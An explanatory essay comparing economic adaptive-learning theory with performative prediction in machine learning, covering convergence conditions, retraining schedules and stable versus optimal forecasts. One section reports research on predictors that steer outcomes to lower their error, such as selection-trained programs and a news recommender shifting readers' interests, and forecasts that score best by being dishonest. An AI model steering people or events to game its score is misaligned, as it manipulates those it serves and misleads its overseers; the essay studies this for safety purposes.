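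Christiano, Eichenbaum and Johannsen (2026) prove in *Slow Learning* that the same power law holds without noise in a large class of nonlinear models with several coefficients, except from special starting points that converge faster. In these models, b is the largest real part among the eigenvalues. As an earlier draft by Christiano and colleagues explains, the gap closes exponentially in the differential equation's time variable, but that variable grows like the logarithm of calendar time, so the gap closes as a power law in calendar time.

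Noise adds a second threshold, at b = 0.5. Below it, the forecast error eventually shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations, as in ordinary statistics. Between 0.5 and 1, the error shrinks more slowly, at the power-law rate, because the effect of random errors in the first few observations fades no faster than that of a wrong initial guess.

### Too slow to matter?

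Christiano and colleagues use these rates to argue against rational expectations as a guide to policy. Their main example is a New Keynesian model in which firms and unions can change prices and wages only occasionally. A union that expects inflation asks for a higher wage now, which raises firms' costs and produces some of the expected inflation. With ordinary parameter values, b is 0.84. Closing two thirds of the gap between people's initial beliefs and the equilibrium then takes 881 quarters according to the power law, and 2,343 quarters in a simulation. In a larger model with estimated parameters, b is 0.89 and the power law gives 33,100 quarters. A small change in b can change these figures by centuries, so it would be a mistake to take them literally, but all of them are far longer than an economy stays the same.

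Even perfectly rational learners can learn slowly. Vives (1993), in *How Fast do Rational Agents Learn?*, studied traders who use Bayes' rule to infer an unknown value from market prices. Their error shrinks in inverse proportion to the sixth root of the number of trading periods, so halving it takes 64 times as many periods. Christiano and colleagues quote Vives's remark that in a changing world "'slow' convergence may mean no convergence".

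Thomas Sargent, one of the founders of the learning literature, has conceded much of this. Moll (2024), in *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models*, recounts that Sargent had reservations about adaptive algorithms as theories of what happens in real time, but liked them "as devices for selecting equilibria". Selecting an equilibrium only requires knowing whether b is above or below 1. An economist choosing between two equilibria can accept this defence, but it probably won't satisfy the operator of a forecasting system, who needs to know where the forecasts will be next year.

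Another reply is that b is not always close to 1. In the model with b = 0.84, making wages fully flexible lowers b to 0.26, and two thirds of the gap closes in 5 or 6 quarters. If wages stay sticky but the central bank raises its interest rate by 2.5 points instead of 1.5 for each extra point of inflation, b is 0.55 and the time needed to close two thirds of the gap falls to between 12 and 24 quarters. The policy that makes an equilibrium learnable can therefore also speed up learning.

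Equal weighting also slows convergence. QuantEcon's *Adaptation in Artificial Economies*, a guide to one of Sargent's books, notes that the rate of convergence can depend on details of the algorithm. Christiano and colleagues set constant gains aside because, they argue, a declining gain arises naturally when Bayesians learn about fixed parameters. A constant gain closes the same fraction of the gap every period. With b = 0.84 and g = 0.05, it would close two thirds of the gap in 137 quarters, which is far fewer than 881 but still 34 years.

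A gain can also decline more slowly than 1/t. Moll gives the two standard conditions for convergence. The gains must add up to infinity, so that the learner can move away from any starting point, and their squares must have a finite sum, so that the noise dies out. Gains of 1/t^0.6 meet both conditions. With b = 0.95, they halve the gap in about 100 observations, instead of a million with gains of 1/t, but the forecasts are noisier along the way.

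Slow learning is a stronger argument against studying the equilibrium than against studying learning. Christiano and colleagues simulate a rise in government spending while interest rates are stuck at zero. Under rational expectations, each extra dollar of spending raises output by $3.95, because people immediately expect more inflation, which makes borrowing cheaper in real terms. When people are learning instead, their expectations barely move, and each extra dollar raises output by about $1 for at least the first five years.

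### Learners who never settle

With a constant gain, the newest outcome has weight g, the one before it g(1 − g), the next g(1 − g)², and so on. This weighting is sensible if m might change. Evans and McGough report that macroeconomic models of quarterly data typically use gains between 0.01 and 0.05. With a gain of 0.02, an outcome loses half its weight in about 34 quarters. A larger gain makes the forecast respond to changes sooner but filters out less noise.

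Because the gain never shrinks, the noise never averages out, and forecasts keep fluctuating around the fixed point instead of settling on it. Economists call this perpetual learning. Feedback makes the fluctuations larger and slower to fade. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 10 and g is 0.05. Without feedback, the forecast has a standard deviation of 1.6 around the fixed point, and a departure takes about 14 periods to shrink by half. With b = 0.95, the standard deviation is 7.1 and the same shrinkage takes about 280 periods. Someone who looked at a few years of such a record would see trends in it, even though m was constant.

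The outcomes become more variable too. Their variance, relative to what it would be at the fixed point, is

1 + b² × g / ((1 − b) × (2 − g(1 − b)))

With g = 0.1, the ratio is 1.03 for b = 0.5, 1.4 for b = 0.9 and 5.9 for b = 0.99. Evans and McGough plot the ratio for this gain and find that it grows without limit as b approaches either end of the stable range, 1 or −19. They suggest the effect could help explain why share prices fluctuate more than dividends seem to justify.

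They also simulate a crop market in which the government suddenly imposes a 50% sales tax. Farmers plant less and the price jumps. Farmers with rational expectations adjust at once. Constant-gain learners, who forecast from a constant and a cost variable, at first wrongly conclude from the jump that costs affect prices more than they had thought. They cut planting again and the price overshoots. New data soon correct the mistake, and their estimates then fluctuate around the new equilibrium. Learners who weighted all 500 earlier seasons equally would have reacted far less to the first surprise but taken far longer to learn about the tax.

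### Rare escapes

In the linear loop, the average pull back towards the fixed point gets stronger as the forecast moves away from it, so a large departure takes a long run of bad luck. Sargent's 1999 book *The Conquest of American Inflation* describes a model in which a little bad luck can cause a large departure, because the learner's decisions determine what it can learn from the next data.

The learner is a government that believes higher inflation lowers unemployment. It estimates the size of this effect with a constant gain and sets an inflation target accordingly. But only unexpected inflation lowers unemployment, and the public foresees the target. While the target is steady, all the variation in inflation is unexpected, so the data keep showing the trade-off and the government keeps inflation high. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium because the government's belief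 fits the data that its own policy generates, even though the belief is wrong about what would happen under another policy.

Now suppose a run of shocks happens to weaken the estimated trade-off. The government lowers its target. The public foresees this, so inflation falls and unemployment doesn't rise. The data now contain a large change in inflation with no matching change in unemployment, which weakens the estimate further, and the target falls again. Inflation soon approaches the low rate the government would have chosen if it could have committed in advance.

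Cho, Williams and Sargent (2002), in *Escaping Nash Inflation*, model these escapes with two differential equations. One describes the average pull towards the equilibrium, and the other describes the route by which the government's beliefs leave it. They derive the second from the theory of large deviations, which studies the most likely way for an unlikely event to happen. Escapes begin at random times but follow a fairly predictable path. The government ends up believing that even surprise inflation has no effect on unemployment, which is too strong a version of the truth. Low inflation is therefore not an equilibrium, as Cho and Sargent note in an earlier working paper of the same title. Once the target is steady again, all variation in inflation is a surprise, so the trade-off reappears in the data and inflation drifts back up. QuantEcon's *Escaping Nash Inflation* describes simulations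 in which the government repeatedly escapes and spends long spells near low inflation.

According to the dictionary entry *Learning in Macroeconomics*, Sargent proposed that the fall in US inflation between 1982 and 1999 might have been such an escape. One historical episode isn't enough evidence to rule out the simpler explanation that central bankers had come to understand the economy better. But the model does show that a learner can repeatedly leave a unique, stable equilibrium without any outside change.

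Escapes become much rarer as the gain gets smaller. In the linear loop, when the gain is small, cutting it to a quarter halves the standard deviation of the forecast. A departure that was three standard deviations away is then six away, and its probability at any moment drops from about 1 in 700 to about 1 in a billion. If the gain falls towards zero, as under equal weighting, escapes eventually stop.

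### A recent window or the full archive

Many operators retrain on the last K batches, weighted equally, and drop everything older. No row in the table matches this schedule exactly. Evans and McGough list this rule, applied to prices, among those that people seem to use in experiments. The results below are calculations from the linear equation, not published findings about AI systems.

Training on the last K batches converges if b is between −K and 1. At b = −K, each new gap equals minus the sum of the previous K gaps, so any K + 1 consecutive gaps add up to zero and the forecasts repeat the same cycle indefinitely. The road with b = −3 needs at least four batches. With exactly four, its forecasts run 61, 57, 63, 59 and 60 as before. The first outcome then drops out of the window, and the forecasts move to 60.8, 57.9 and 61.7 before the swings slowly fade. An operator who cut the window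 from twelve months of data to two, hoping for fresher forecasts, would make this road's forecasts swing more and more widely.

Exponential discounting with a gain of g = 2/(K + 1) gives the data the same average age as a window of K batches and has the same stability limits. A twelve-batch window corresponds to a gain of about 0.15.

Under self-reinforcing feedback, keeping more past data slows convergence instead. Suppose b is 0.95 and a platform retrains every month. Training on only the newest month halves the gap in 14 months, while a twelve-month window takes about 90 months and the full archive takes hundreds of thousands. Having millions of examples in each batch reduces the noise but doesn't speed up convergence, because they all come from the same deployed model and t counts retrainings. Training on only the newest month also makes the forecast vary more around the fixed point,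 with a standard deviation about 3.2 times the noise in one month's average, compared with about 1.2 times for discounting at the gain of 0.15.

A model trained on the full archive also responds slowly to real change. If m shifts after 100 batches and b is 0.5, the model needs another 300 batches to close half the new gap.

Even keeping the full archive guarantees convergence for every b below 1 only if the batches stay roughly the same size. If the platform grows so that each batch has twice as many examples as the last, the newest batch always makes up about half the archive. The gain then stays near 0.5 however long the operator keeps the data, and at b = −3 the swings no longer die out. Developers of generative models face a related choice between adding synthetic data to the old training set and replacing the old set with it, but their feedback loop involves a whole distribution rather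 than a single forecast.

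## Retraining a machine-learning model when its influence is weak

Most learners in the economic theory keep their old data. Machine-learning theorists started with a procedure in which the operator discards the old data and retrains each time on only the newest batch. In the 2020 paper that named performative prediction, Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt proved that even this procedure converges if the deployed model influences its own data weakly enough.

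### From one prediction to a whole dataset

Suppose a bank uses a model to predict which borrowers will default and charges more interest to those with a high predicted risk, which makes them more likely to default. Applicants react too, for instance by closing credit lines that raise their predicted risk. Deploying the model therefore changes both the applicants' recorded features and their outcomes, and a single coefficient b can't describe both changes. Perdomo and colleagues instead use a distribution map, a function that takes each possible model to the distribution of data the bank would see after deploying it. In the one-variable equation, the map takes a prediction p to outcomes scattered around m + b × p.

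The distribution map depends only on the current model. As *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains, this means people react to each model as if it were the first one deployed. Real borrowers may take years to adjust, and may still be reacting to the previous model when the next one arrives. In 2022, Gavin Brown, Shlomi Hod and Iden Kalemaj allowed for these delayed reactions and still proved convergence, under a similar limit on how strongly people react.

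A model's risk is its average loss over a distribution. Newest-batch retraining is formally called repeated risk minimisation. Each new model has the lowest risk on the distribution that the previous model induced. The basic theory assumes that the operator has enough data to know each distribution exactly.

### The convergence theorem

The theorem depends on three quantities. The first is sensitivity, the furthest the data can move when the model changes by one unit. Perdomo and colleagues measure the data's movement with the earth mover's distance, which treats two distributions as piles of sand and finds the shortest average distance the sand has to travel to turn one pile into the other. If one extra second of predicted watch time adds half a second to everybody's real watch time, the sensitivity is 0.5.

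The smoothness constant limits how much the slope of the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. Training looks for the model at which the average slope is zero, so the constant also limits how far a shift in the data can move that average away from zero. Despite the name, a larger smoothness constant means a less smooth loss.

Strong convexity measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum. The slope must rise by at least this amount for every unit the model moves away from the best one. Tilting a steep bowl barely moves a marble at the bottom, but tilting a nearly flat plate makes the marble roll a long way.

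Repeated risk minimisation converges to a unique performatively stable model if

sensitivity × smoothness ÷ strong convexity < 1

Each round multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most this ratio. If the ratio is 0.5, seven rounds reduce the distance to less than 1% of what it was. If it is 0.9, the same reduction can take 44 rounds.

*The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) gives a short proof for several interacting models. The argument for a single model starts with two possible models, A and B, that are one unit apart.

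1. The data they induce differ by at most the sensitivity. At any candidate model, the slopes of the average loss on the two datasets therefore differ by at most sensitivity × smoothness.
2. Now consider the model that fits B's data best. The slope on B's data is zero there, so the slope on A's data is at most sensitivity × smoothness.
3. On A's data, the slope grows by at least the strong convexity for each unit of distance from A's own best fit. The two retrained models can therefore be no further apart than the ratio.

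If the ratio is below 1, retraining always brings two models closer together. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, there is then exactly one fixed point, and repeated retraining converges to it from any starting model. Unlike the 1954 argument for correct public forecasts, this proof also provides a method for finding the fixed point.

For the one-variable equation, let the loss be half the squared error. Its slope is the prediction minus the outcome, which changes by one unit when either of them changes by one unit, so smoothness and strong convexity both equal 1. The sensitivity is the absolute value of b. The condition therefore requires b to lie between −1 and 1, which matches the previous section's rule for newest-batch retraining.

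### When an assumption fails

Perdomo and colleagues show that if any one of the three assumptions is dropped, retraining can fail to converge. The need for strong convexity is the most surprising, because in ordinary machine learning it usually just makes training faster. Suppose the loss is outcome × prediction, which is not strongly convex, with predictions between −1 and 1, and the outcome is only 0.01 × prediction. The stable prediction is 0. But if the first prediction is 0.5, the outcome is slightly positive, so the prediction with the lowest loss is −1. That makes the outcome slightly negative, so the next prediction is 1. The predictions then alternate between −1 and 1 forever, and weakening the feedback further wouldn't help.

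Adding a penalty of δ/2 × prediction² to the loss would fix this example if δ were above 0.01, because it adds the missing curvature. Perdomo and colleagues suggest such a penalty for losses that are convex but not strongly convex. However, the penalty can make the stable prediction too low. For the video with m = 30 and b = 0.5, half the squared error plus a penalty with δ = 0.1 gives a stable prediction of 30/(1 + 0.1 − 0.5) = 50 seconds, but viewers then watch for 55.

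Without smoothness, a tiny shift in the data can move the best model a long way. Suppose a platform gives a "needs promotion" score of 100 to any video that people watch for less than a minute and 0 to the rest, and each point adds 0.01 seconds of watch time. A video that would get 59.5 seconds without help gets 60.5 with a score of 100. Its next score is therefore 0, its watch time falls back to 59.5, and its score returns to 100. The feedback is weak and squared error on the score is strongly convex, but the cut-off at one minute turns a one-second change in watch time into a 100-point change in score.

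The remaining possibility is that people react too strongly, as on the road with b = −1.5. Here the theorem describes only the worst case. Some loops with a ratio above 1 still converge, but the ratio alone isn't enough to identify them.

### Small updates and limited data

Operators often adjust a model slightly instead of refitting it. In stochastic gradient descent, each new example moves the model a small step in the direction that reduces the loss on that example. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a 2020 result showing that this method converges to the stable model under the same condition on the ratio, if the steps shrink at a suitable rate. An operator can deploy the model after every step or take many steps between deployments. Deploying after every step works well when feedback is weak, because the data hardly change. When feedback is stronger, taking more steps between deployments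 converges faster and needs fewer deployments, but requires more data in total.

With finite data, the original guarantee for full retraining is much weaker. It requires a ratio below one half, and the number of examples needed per round grows exponentially with the number of recorded variables. For ten variables, halving the permitted error multiplies the required data by about a thousand. Later results are less demanding. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) keeps the condition that the ratio is below 1, but has the operator discard the early rounds to remove most of the initial error and average the models from later rounds to reduce noise. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) adds confidence regions to measure the uncertainty in the current estimate, which a convergence proof doesn't provide.

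Testing a model on only some of the people it will eventually serve creates a further problem. A navigation company might try new route predictions in San Francisco before releasing them across the Bay Area. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies how well such a test predicts the wider result when both groups react to the predictions. In the worst case, the test drivers' reactions make the predictions look right, while other drivers' reactions make them wrong. The guaranteed accuracy falls as more people change their behaviour in response, so the more an operator changes the world with a model, the harder it is to learn about the world from that model's data.

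### Tighter limits and older data

Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) showed in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that the original convergence rate is the best possible. For some problems that satisfy all the assumptions, retraining converges exactly as slowly as the theorem allows, so a better general guarantee needs either stronger assumptions or a different way of retraining.

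Another way of retraining fits each new model to a mixture of the latest data and earlier snapshots. The analysis of this method uses a version of the theory that requires the loss to be strongly convex in the predictions instead of the parameters, which suits neural networks because their loss is generally not convex in the parameters. This version measures sensitivity differently and has its own ratio, which must again be below 1 if the operator uses only the newest data. Averaging the last two snapshots raises that limit to about 1.155.

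That is a small gain compared with what the linear equation suggests, where a two-batch window moves the lower limit of the stable range for b from −1 to −2. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the ratios differ. The linear equation also shows why no general theorem can guarantee much improvement from ordinary averaging, because no set of positive weights on past data helps if b is above 1. Khorsandi and colleagues also proved that, under the original assumptions, even the best weighting, with negative weights allowed, can at most halve the ratio in the worst case.

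Khorsandi and colleagues then simulated a lender using a real credit dataset. Applicants with a high predicted risk of default were more likely to have some features redrawn at random, to represent people changing their applications. The researchers measured how much the model's loss changed when deploying it shifted the data. Training on two snapshots instead of one nearly halved this change in the early rounds, and some benefit remained after 50 rounds. Using more snapshots helped further, although using all the data was hardly better than using the latest half. Their proof gives its best result for two snapshots, so the theory doesn't yet explain why using more did better. Because the applicants' reactions were invented, the experiment is evidence about the retraining method but not about how borrowers behave.

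### The same loop in economics

The two fields use different terms for much of the same mathematics. The table matches the terms by comparing their definitions; the correspondence is not a published theorem.

| Economics | Machine learning | One-variable equation |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived law of motion | Deployed model | prediction p |
| Actual law of motion | Distribution that the model induces | m + b × p + noise |
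| T-map | One round of repeated risk minimisation | p becomes m + b × p |
| Rational expectations equilibrium | Performatively stable model | p = m/(1 − b) |
| Convergence when T applies in full | Theorem of 2020 | b between −1 and 1 |
| E-stability | Retraining on all batches, equally weighted | b below 1 |

The fourth row applies only when the loss is squared error and the model can express the true average outcome. If the model cannot express that average, the economic counterpart is a restricted perceptions equilibrium.

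The machine-learning condition is stricter than E-stability, partly because retraining on only the newest batch overshoots when b is below −1. It is also stricter because sensitivity is measured as a distance, which has no sign, so the theorem limits self-defeating feedback as strictly as self-reinforcing feedback. It gives no guarantee for the road with b = −1.5, where averaging all past days works.

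In the linear equation, gradient descent converges whenever b is below 1, provided its steps are small and keep shrinking. The general theorem covers a narrower range. In its proof, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare the step the operator actually takes with the step that the stable model's data would suggest. The difference is a bias, and the ratio limits its size. If the ratio is below 1, the two steps always point less than 90 degrees apart, so the operator makes progress. With b = −3, the bias is three times as large as the ideal step, but it points in the same direction and speeds the learner up. The theorem excludes this case because the proof uses only the size of the bias and so has to allow for it pointing the wrong way.

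When a model makes several predictions, the condition can be stricter than necessary even for newest-batch retraining. Suppose each extra second of predicted watch time for a trailer adds 3 seconds to the watch time of the film it advertises, and nothing else responds to predictions. The model predicts the trailer's watch time correctly after one round of retraining and the film's after two. But the sensitivity is 3, so the original theorem doesn't guarantee convergence.

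Mahrous and Di Pietro avoid this problem by recording in a matrix which models affect which, and how strongly. Convergence requires only that the matrix's spectral radius, the size of its largest eigenvalue, be below 1. If different models predict the trailer and the film, the matrix has a single non-zero entry and its spectral radius is 0. If 100 models are arranged in a circle and each affects only the next, this condition allows each effect to be anything below 1, whereas an earlier condition required it to be below 0.1. When the spectral radius is above 1, Mahrous and Di Pietro construct cases in which any learners with only local information keep losing accuracy for a long time. Their matrix still records the size of each effect but not its sign, so the condition remains stricter than E-stability for self-defeating feedback.

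Hardt and Mendler-Dünner list three ways performative prediction differs from economic forecasting: the family of models is limited, predictions affect people's features as well as their outcomes, and each person gets a separate prediction instead of everyone getting one public number. They use the first difference to explain why a stable model need not be optimal. The list fits a comparison with the work of the 1950s better than one with adaptive learning, where economists have also studied forecasters with limited models. Moll argues that in economies with many different kinds of households, a forecasting rule can simplify the problem only if it is too limited to reach rational expectations. Stable and optimal models can also differ for reasons other than a limited model, as they do for the simplest possible forecast.

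### Stable and optimal forecasts

Suppose a yes/no event has probability 0.4 + 0.3p when the published forecast is p. The stable forecast solves p = 0.4 + 0.3p, which gives 0.4/0.7, or about 0.571. The model is flexible enough to match the true probability exactly because the forecast is a single number.

If the forecaster publishes p and the true probability is q, the average squared error is

q × (1 − q) + (p − q)²

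The first term is the unavoidable uncertainty about the event, which is largest when q is one half. The second is the penalty for a wrong probability. At the stable forecast, the second term is zero and the loss is 0.2449. Substituting q = 0.4 + 0.3p gives a loss of 0.4 − 0.5p + 0.4p², which has a minimum of 0.2438 at p = 0.625.

The optimal forecast is therefore wrong on average, since the event happens 58.75% of the time when the forecaster announces 62.5%. Its loss is still lower than that of the 57.1% forecast because the higher forecast moves the event's probability further from 50%, which reduces the uncertainty by more than the error adds. If the operator kept retraining on the resulting data, the forecast would fall to 58.75%, then 57.6%, and soon return to about 57.1%.

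Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie close together when the sensitivity is low and the loss function curves sharply. With weak feedback, an operator therefore loses little by settling for a stable model. Stability is also easier to verify than optimality. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that the operator only has to refit the model on the data it shaped and check that nothing changes, whereas proving that a model is optimal requires knowing what would happen under every alternative.

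Retraining can converge to a forecast far from the one with the lowest loss. If a forecast of p makes the event's probability 0.25 + 0.6p, retraining converges to a forecast of 62.5%, with a loss of 0.234. A forecast of 100% makes the event happen 85% of the time and has a loss of only 0.15. In linear cases like this one, the best forecast is always 0% or 100% when b, the coefficient on p, is above 0.5.

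The problem affects proper scoring rules in general, not just squared error. These rules give forecasters the best average score for reporting the true probability, but they assume that the forecast doesn't affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces this assumption to an explicit statement in a 1956 paper by McCarthy. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that, for every strictly proper rule, the event's probability can respond to the forecast in ways that make the best-scoring forecast dishonest, even though a unique honest one exists. Under fairly mild conditions on how the responses vary, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly honest, unless it is at an extreme such as 0% or 100%.

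They also limit how far the forecast can be from the true probability. For squared error and two outcomes, the gap is at most the size of b times the forecast's distance from 50%. In the first example, that is 0.3 × 0.125 = 0.0375, which is exactly the gap between 62.5% and 58.75%. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 random linear responses with five possible outcomes. On average, the straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10.

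With only two outcomes, a different scoring rule can make the gap arbitrarily small. But the rule has to penalize the same error exponentially more at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained with it might forecast badly where errors are penalized lightly. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the gap arbitrarily small for every response of a given strength.

Honesty doesn't determine which self-consistent forecast is best for the people it concerns. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper whose AI forecasts the probability of a bank run, and whose readers withdraw money if the forecast alarms them. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each match the resulting probability of a run. Expected squared error is the same at 10% and 90%, so a score based only on accuracy gives no reason to prefer the forecast that leaves the bank safer. The slope, calculated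 from their response curve, is 0.4 at 10%, 1.2 at 60% and 0.64 at 90%. Retraining would therefore end at 10% if the first forecast was below 60%, and at 90% if it was above.

### Whether training rewards steering

The difference between stable and optimal forecasts matters for safety because an optimal forecaster can reduce its error by changing the outcomes it predicts. Whether training rewards this depends on the procedure as well as the loss. In ordinary retraining, the outcomes are already fixed when the new model is fitted, so the procedure rewards only predicting them more accurately. But if an operator deploys several models and then keeps the one with the lowest error, that can be a model that made people more predictable.

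*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested this with very small programs. In one test, the program predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so it should predict zero for each. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number stops being random in the next round and becomes easy to predict. Programs trained with ordinary gradient descent learned to predict zeros. The researchers then kept the same loss function but added population-based training, which trains many programs in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the programs often predicted the second number less accurately, which made the first easier to predict.

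A second test showed that steering can appear without that selection. A program played a game in which a player who cooperated lost half a point immediately but gained a full point in the next round. Krueger and colleagues set the program to ignore future rewards, so it should never have cooperated. In three of five runs, a program using Q-learning, a standard algorithm, kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. It usually repeated its last action, so most of its cooperative rounds came just after other cooperative rounds and included their delayed reward. The algorithm wrongly credited that reward to the current action instead of the previous one.

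The researchers also simulated a news recommender. Readers became more interested in whatever it showed them, and those who disliked its choices used it less. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further, and drove some types of reader away sooner. At equal accuracy, it caused more change than ordinary training only when accuracy was above 60%. The researchers had built the drift into the simulation, so the result shows that selection can speed up such drift, but not how much occurs on real platforms.

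The proposed remedy was to move learners between copies of the environment, so that if one learner made its environment easier, another would benefit. This reduced steering to nearly the level of ordinary training in most of the small tests, but it did not work well in the news simulation.

Later work has mostly tried to remove the reward for steering. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructs a class of scoring rules that discourages manipulation in a model with yes/no events. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes zero-sum competition between predictors. If each predictor's score is its own accuracy minus a rival's, making the event easier to predict raises both accuracies and gives neither predictor an advantage. But when a decision-maker asks what would happen under each of several actions, a predictor can still influence the choice by misreporting some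 of the answers.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes restricting the training process instead. Each training run uses a fixed dataset, and the developer may not choose between versions of the model based on what happened after deployment. Those outcomes can enter a later, larger dataset, but only as ordinary observations. This rule removes the selection that caused the failures in population-based training, but the feedback loop remains because the larger dataset still contains outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. In the bank-run example, a predictor trained this way could still settle on 90%.

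Removing the reward may also not be enough for a more capable system. *Joint Scoring Rules* describes how a model trained only on historical data might generalise in an unintended way, by learning to choose whichever prediction it expects to score best. This rule is harmless while predictions have no effect, but if the model knows after deployment that its predictions influence events, the rule would lead it to steer those events. The programs in Krueger and colleagues' tests were too simple to show whether this happens, because they had no knowledge of the world or of their own effect on it.

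## Retraining when the model's influence is strong

The 2020 theorem does not guarantee that retraining will settle if a model's influence on its data exceeds the contraction limit, or if people's response to a prediction jumps. Such jumps are common because organisations often act only when a prediction crosses a cut-off. Work published in 2026 offers two ways to make retraining settle in these cases. An operator can shrink the predictions, or spread them over many models instead of looking for a single stable one.

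### A loop with no stable model

Suppose a school predicts each pupil's chance of failing an exam and tutors those whose predicted chance is above 50%. For simplicity, assume tutored pupils always pass and the rest always fail. If we write 1 for a fail and 0 for a pass, any prediction above 0.5 leads to an outcome of 0, and any other prediction leads to 1. A school that starts by predicting 0 and retrains on only the newest results would next predict 1, then 0, and keep alternating forever. Perdomo and colleagues used this relationship between predictions and outcomes in their 2020 paper, without the school, to show that a stable model may not exist. Some US school districts do use predicted graduation to direct help, as Kehrenberg and colleagues describe, although real tutoring doesn't always work.

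The best single prediction is 0.5. The pupil then gets no tutoring and fails, which gives a squared error of 0.25. Every other prediction gives a larger error. So 0.5 is performatively optimal, but it isn't stable, because retraining on the resulting data would raise the prediction to 1.

### Stable models that are hard to find

If outcomes respond to predictions without jumps and the predictions have upper and lower limits, a stable model exists. With only one prediction, it is easy to find. The operator deploys the midpoint of the range as the prediction, keeps the upper half of the range if the outcome is above it and the lower half if the outcome is below, and repeats. This search no longer works when many predictions influence each other, because moving one towards its outcome can push the others away from theirs.

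Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) that finding an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete once the ratio from the 2020 theorem is slightly above 1. PPAD is a class of search problems that all reduce to following a path through a huge network from a known starting point. The path must end, so a solution exists, but it may have more steps than any computer could follow. "Complete" means that a fast method for this problem would give a fast method for every problem in the class, including finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player in a game gains by deviating alone. Nobody has found a fast method for any PPAD-complete problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

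The proof starts with any map whose fixed point is hard to find and sets the outcomes to 99% of the current predictions plus 1% of what the map returns. The outcomes nearly repeat the predictions, so the ratio is barely above 1, but the two match only at a fixed point of the hard map. To solve the original problem, the operator has to find the stable model about a hundred times more accurately, which is why the hardness starts at ratios closer to 1 as the required accuracy rises. For an accuracy of 0.001 on the paper's measure, it starts at a ratio of about 1.07.

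The problem remains hard even with squared error and straight-line responses if the predictions are bounded. Without limits on the predictions, a straight-line loop is a system of linear equations. But if each of 100 predictions must lie between 0 and 1, each can be stuck at 0, stuck at 1 or somewhere in between, which makes 3^100 combinations. Anagnostides and colleagues also show, without relying on unproved beliefs about PPAD, that if an operator can learn about a general response only by deploying models and refitting them, the number of rounds needed can grow exponentially with the number of parameters.

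These results describe the worst case. The road with b = −3 has a ratio of 3, yet averaging all past days finds its fixed point in four rounds. In the straight-line case, every hard loop contains some pattern of errors that the feedback returns enlarged in the same direction. Without such a pattern, the problem is what mathematicians call monotone, and standard methods solve it quickly. This point follows from the definitions and is not a result in the paper. Strong feedback is therefore not hard to handle if it is purely self-defeating. Rough answers are also easy to compute when the ratio is slightly above the limit. At a ratio of 1.0001, Anagnostides and colleagues give a fast method whose error is around 0.1, up to a constant.

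A penalty on large predictions, the earlier remedy for a loss with too little curvature, would also lower the ratio. But Anagnostides and colleagues warn that the penalty may remove the meaningful equilibria along with the instability.

### Shrinking the predictions

Hardt studied this penalty in the linear equation. With half the squared error as the loss and a penalty of δ/2 × prediction², one round of retraining gives

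new prediction = (m + b × old prediction) / (1 + δ)

The fixed point is m/(1 + δ − b), and each round of retraining multiplies the distance from it by b/(1 + δ). Retraining therefore converges if |b| < 1 + δ, so for any b, a large enough penalty δ makes it converge.

Take a video with m = 30 seconds and b = 3. Without a penalty, a prediction of 30 leads to 120, then 390, and keeps growing. Hardt suggests setting δ to twice b, which is 6 here. The prediction then settles at 30/4 = 7.5 seconds, a quarter of the stable signal. But viewers watch for 30 + 3 × 7.5 = 52.5 seconds, seven times the prediction. The fixed-point equation shows that the settled prediction is always too low by a factor of 1 + δ. The table gives two other penalties.

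| δ | Prediction (seconds) | Watch time (seconds) | Watch time ÷ prediction | Gap left after each round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 60 | 210 | 3.5 | 86% |
| 6 | 7.5 | 52.5 | 7 | 43% |
| 20 | 1.7 | 35 | 21 | 14% |

A light penalty causes less understatement, but it lets the video reach seven times the watch time it would get without promotion. A heavy penalty removes most of the model's influence and most of the prediction.

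Whether this matters depends on how the predictions are used. A platform that only ranks videos doesn't need to predict the right number of seconds. If b is the same for every video, all the predictions shrink by the same factor and the best video still comes first. Hardt concludes that retraining preserves the ranking but not the absolute numbers. In his example, clicks depend 90% on placement and 10% on quality, but the ranking eventually matches quality.

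The ranking can be wrong when b varies between videos. For example, one video might have m = 30 and not respond to promotion (b = 0), while another has m = 20 and b = 5. With a penalty of δ = 6, the predictions are 30/7 ≈ 4.3 and 20/2 = 10, so the worse video ranks first. The order is right only if δ is above 14. An operator who doesn't know how b varies can't tell whether the penalty is large enough to rank the videos correctly, even after retraining has converged.

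A bank or a navigation service needs the number itself. It can multiply the prediction by 1 + δ, which gives the correct 52.5 seconds in the video example. This works only if the system that decides placement doesn't use the corrected figure, since using it would bring back the original feedback. Grunberg and Modigliani made the same distinction between private and public forecasts in 1954.

For self-defeating feedback, keeping old data works better than a penalty. On the road with m = 240 and b = −3, a penalty of δ = 3 makes the forecast converge, but to 34 cars a minute when 137 arrive. Averaging all past days gives the correct forecast of 60. Small steps also remove the lower limit on b. Hardt proves that if the operator adjusts a linear model slightly after each new example, with suitably shrinking steps, the model converges whenever b is below 1 + δ. With no penalty, this is the E-stability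 condition.

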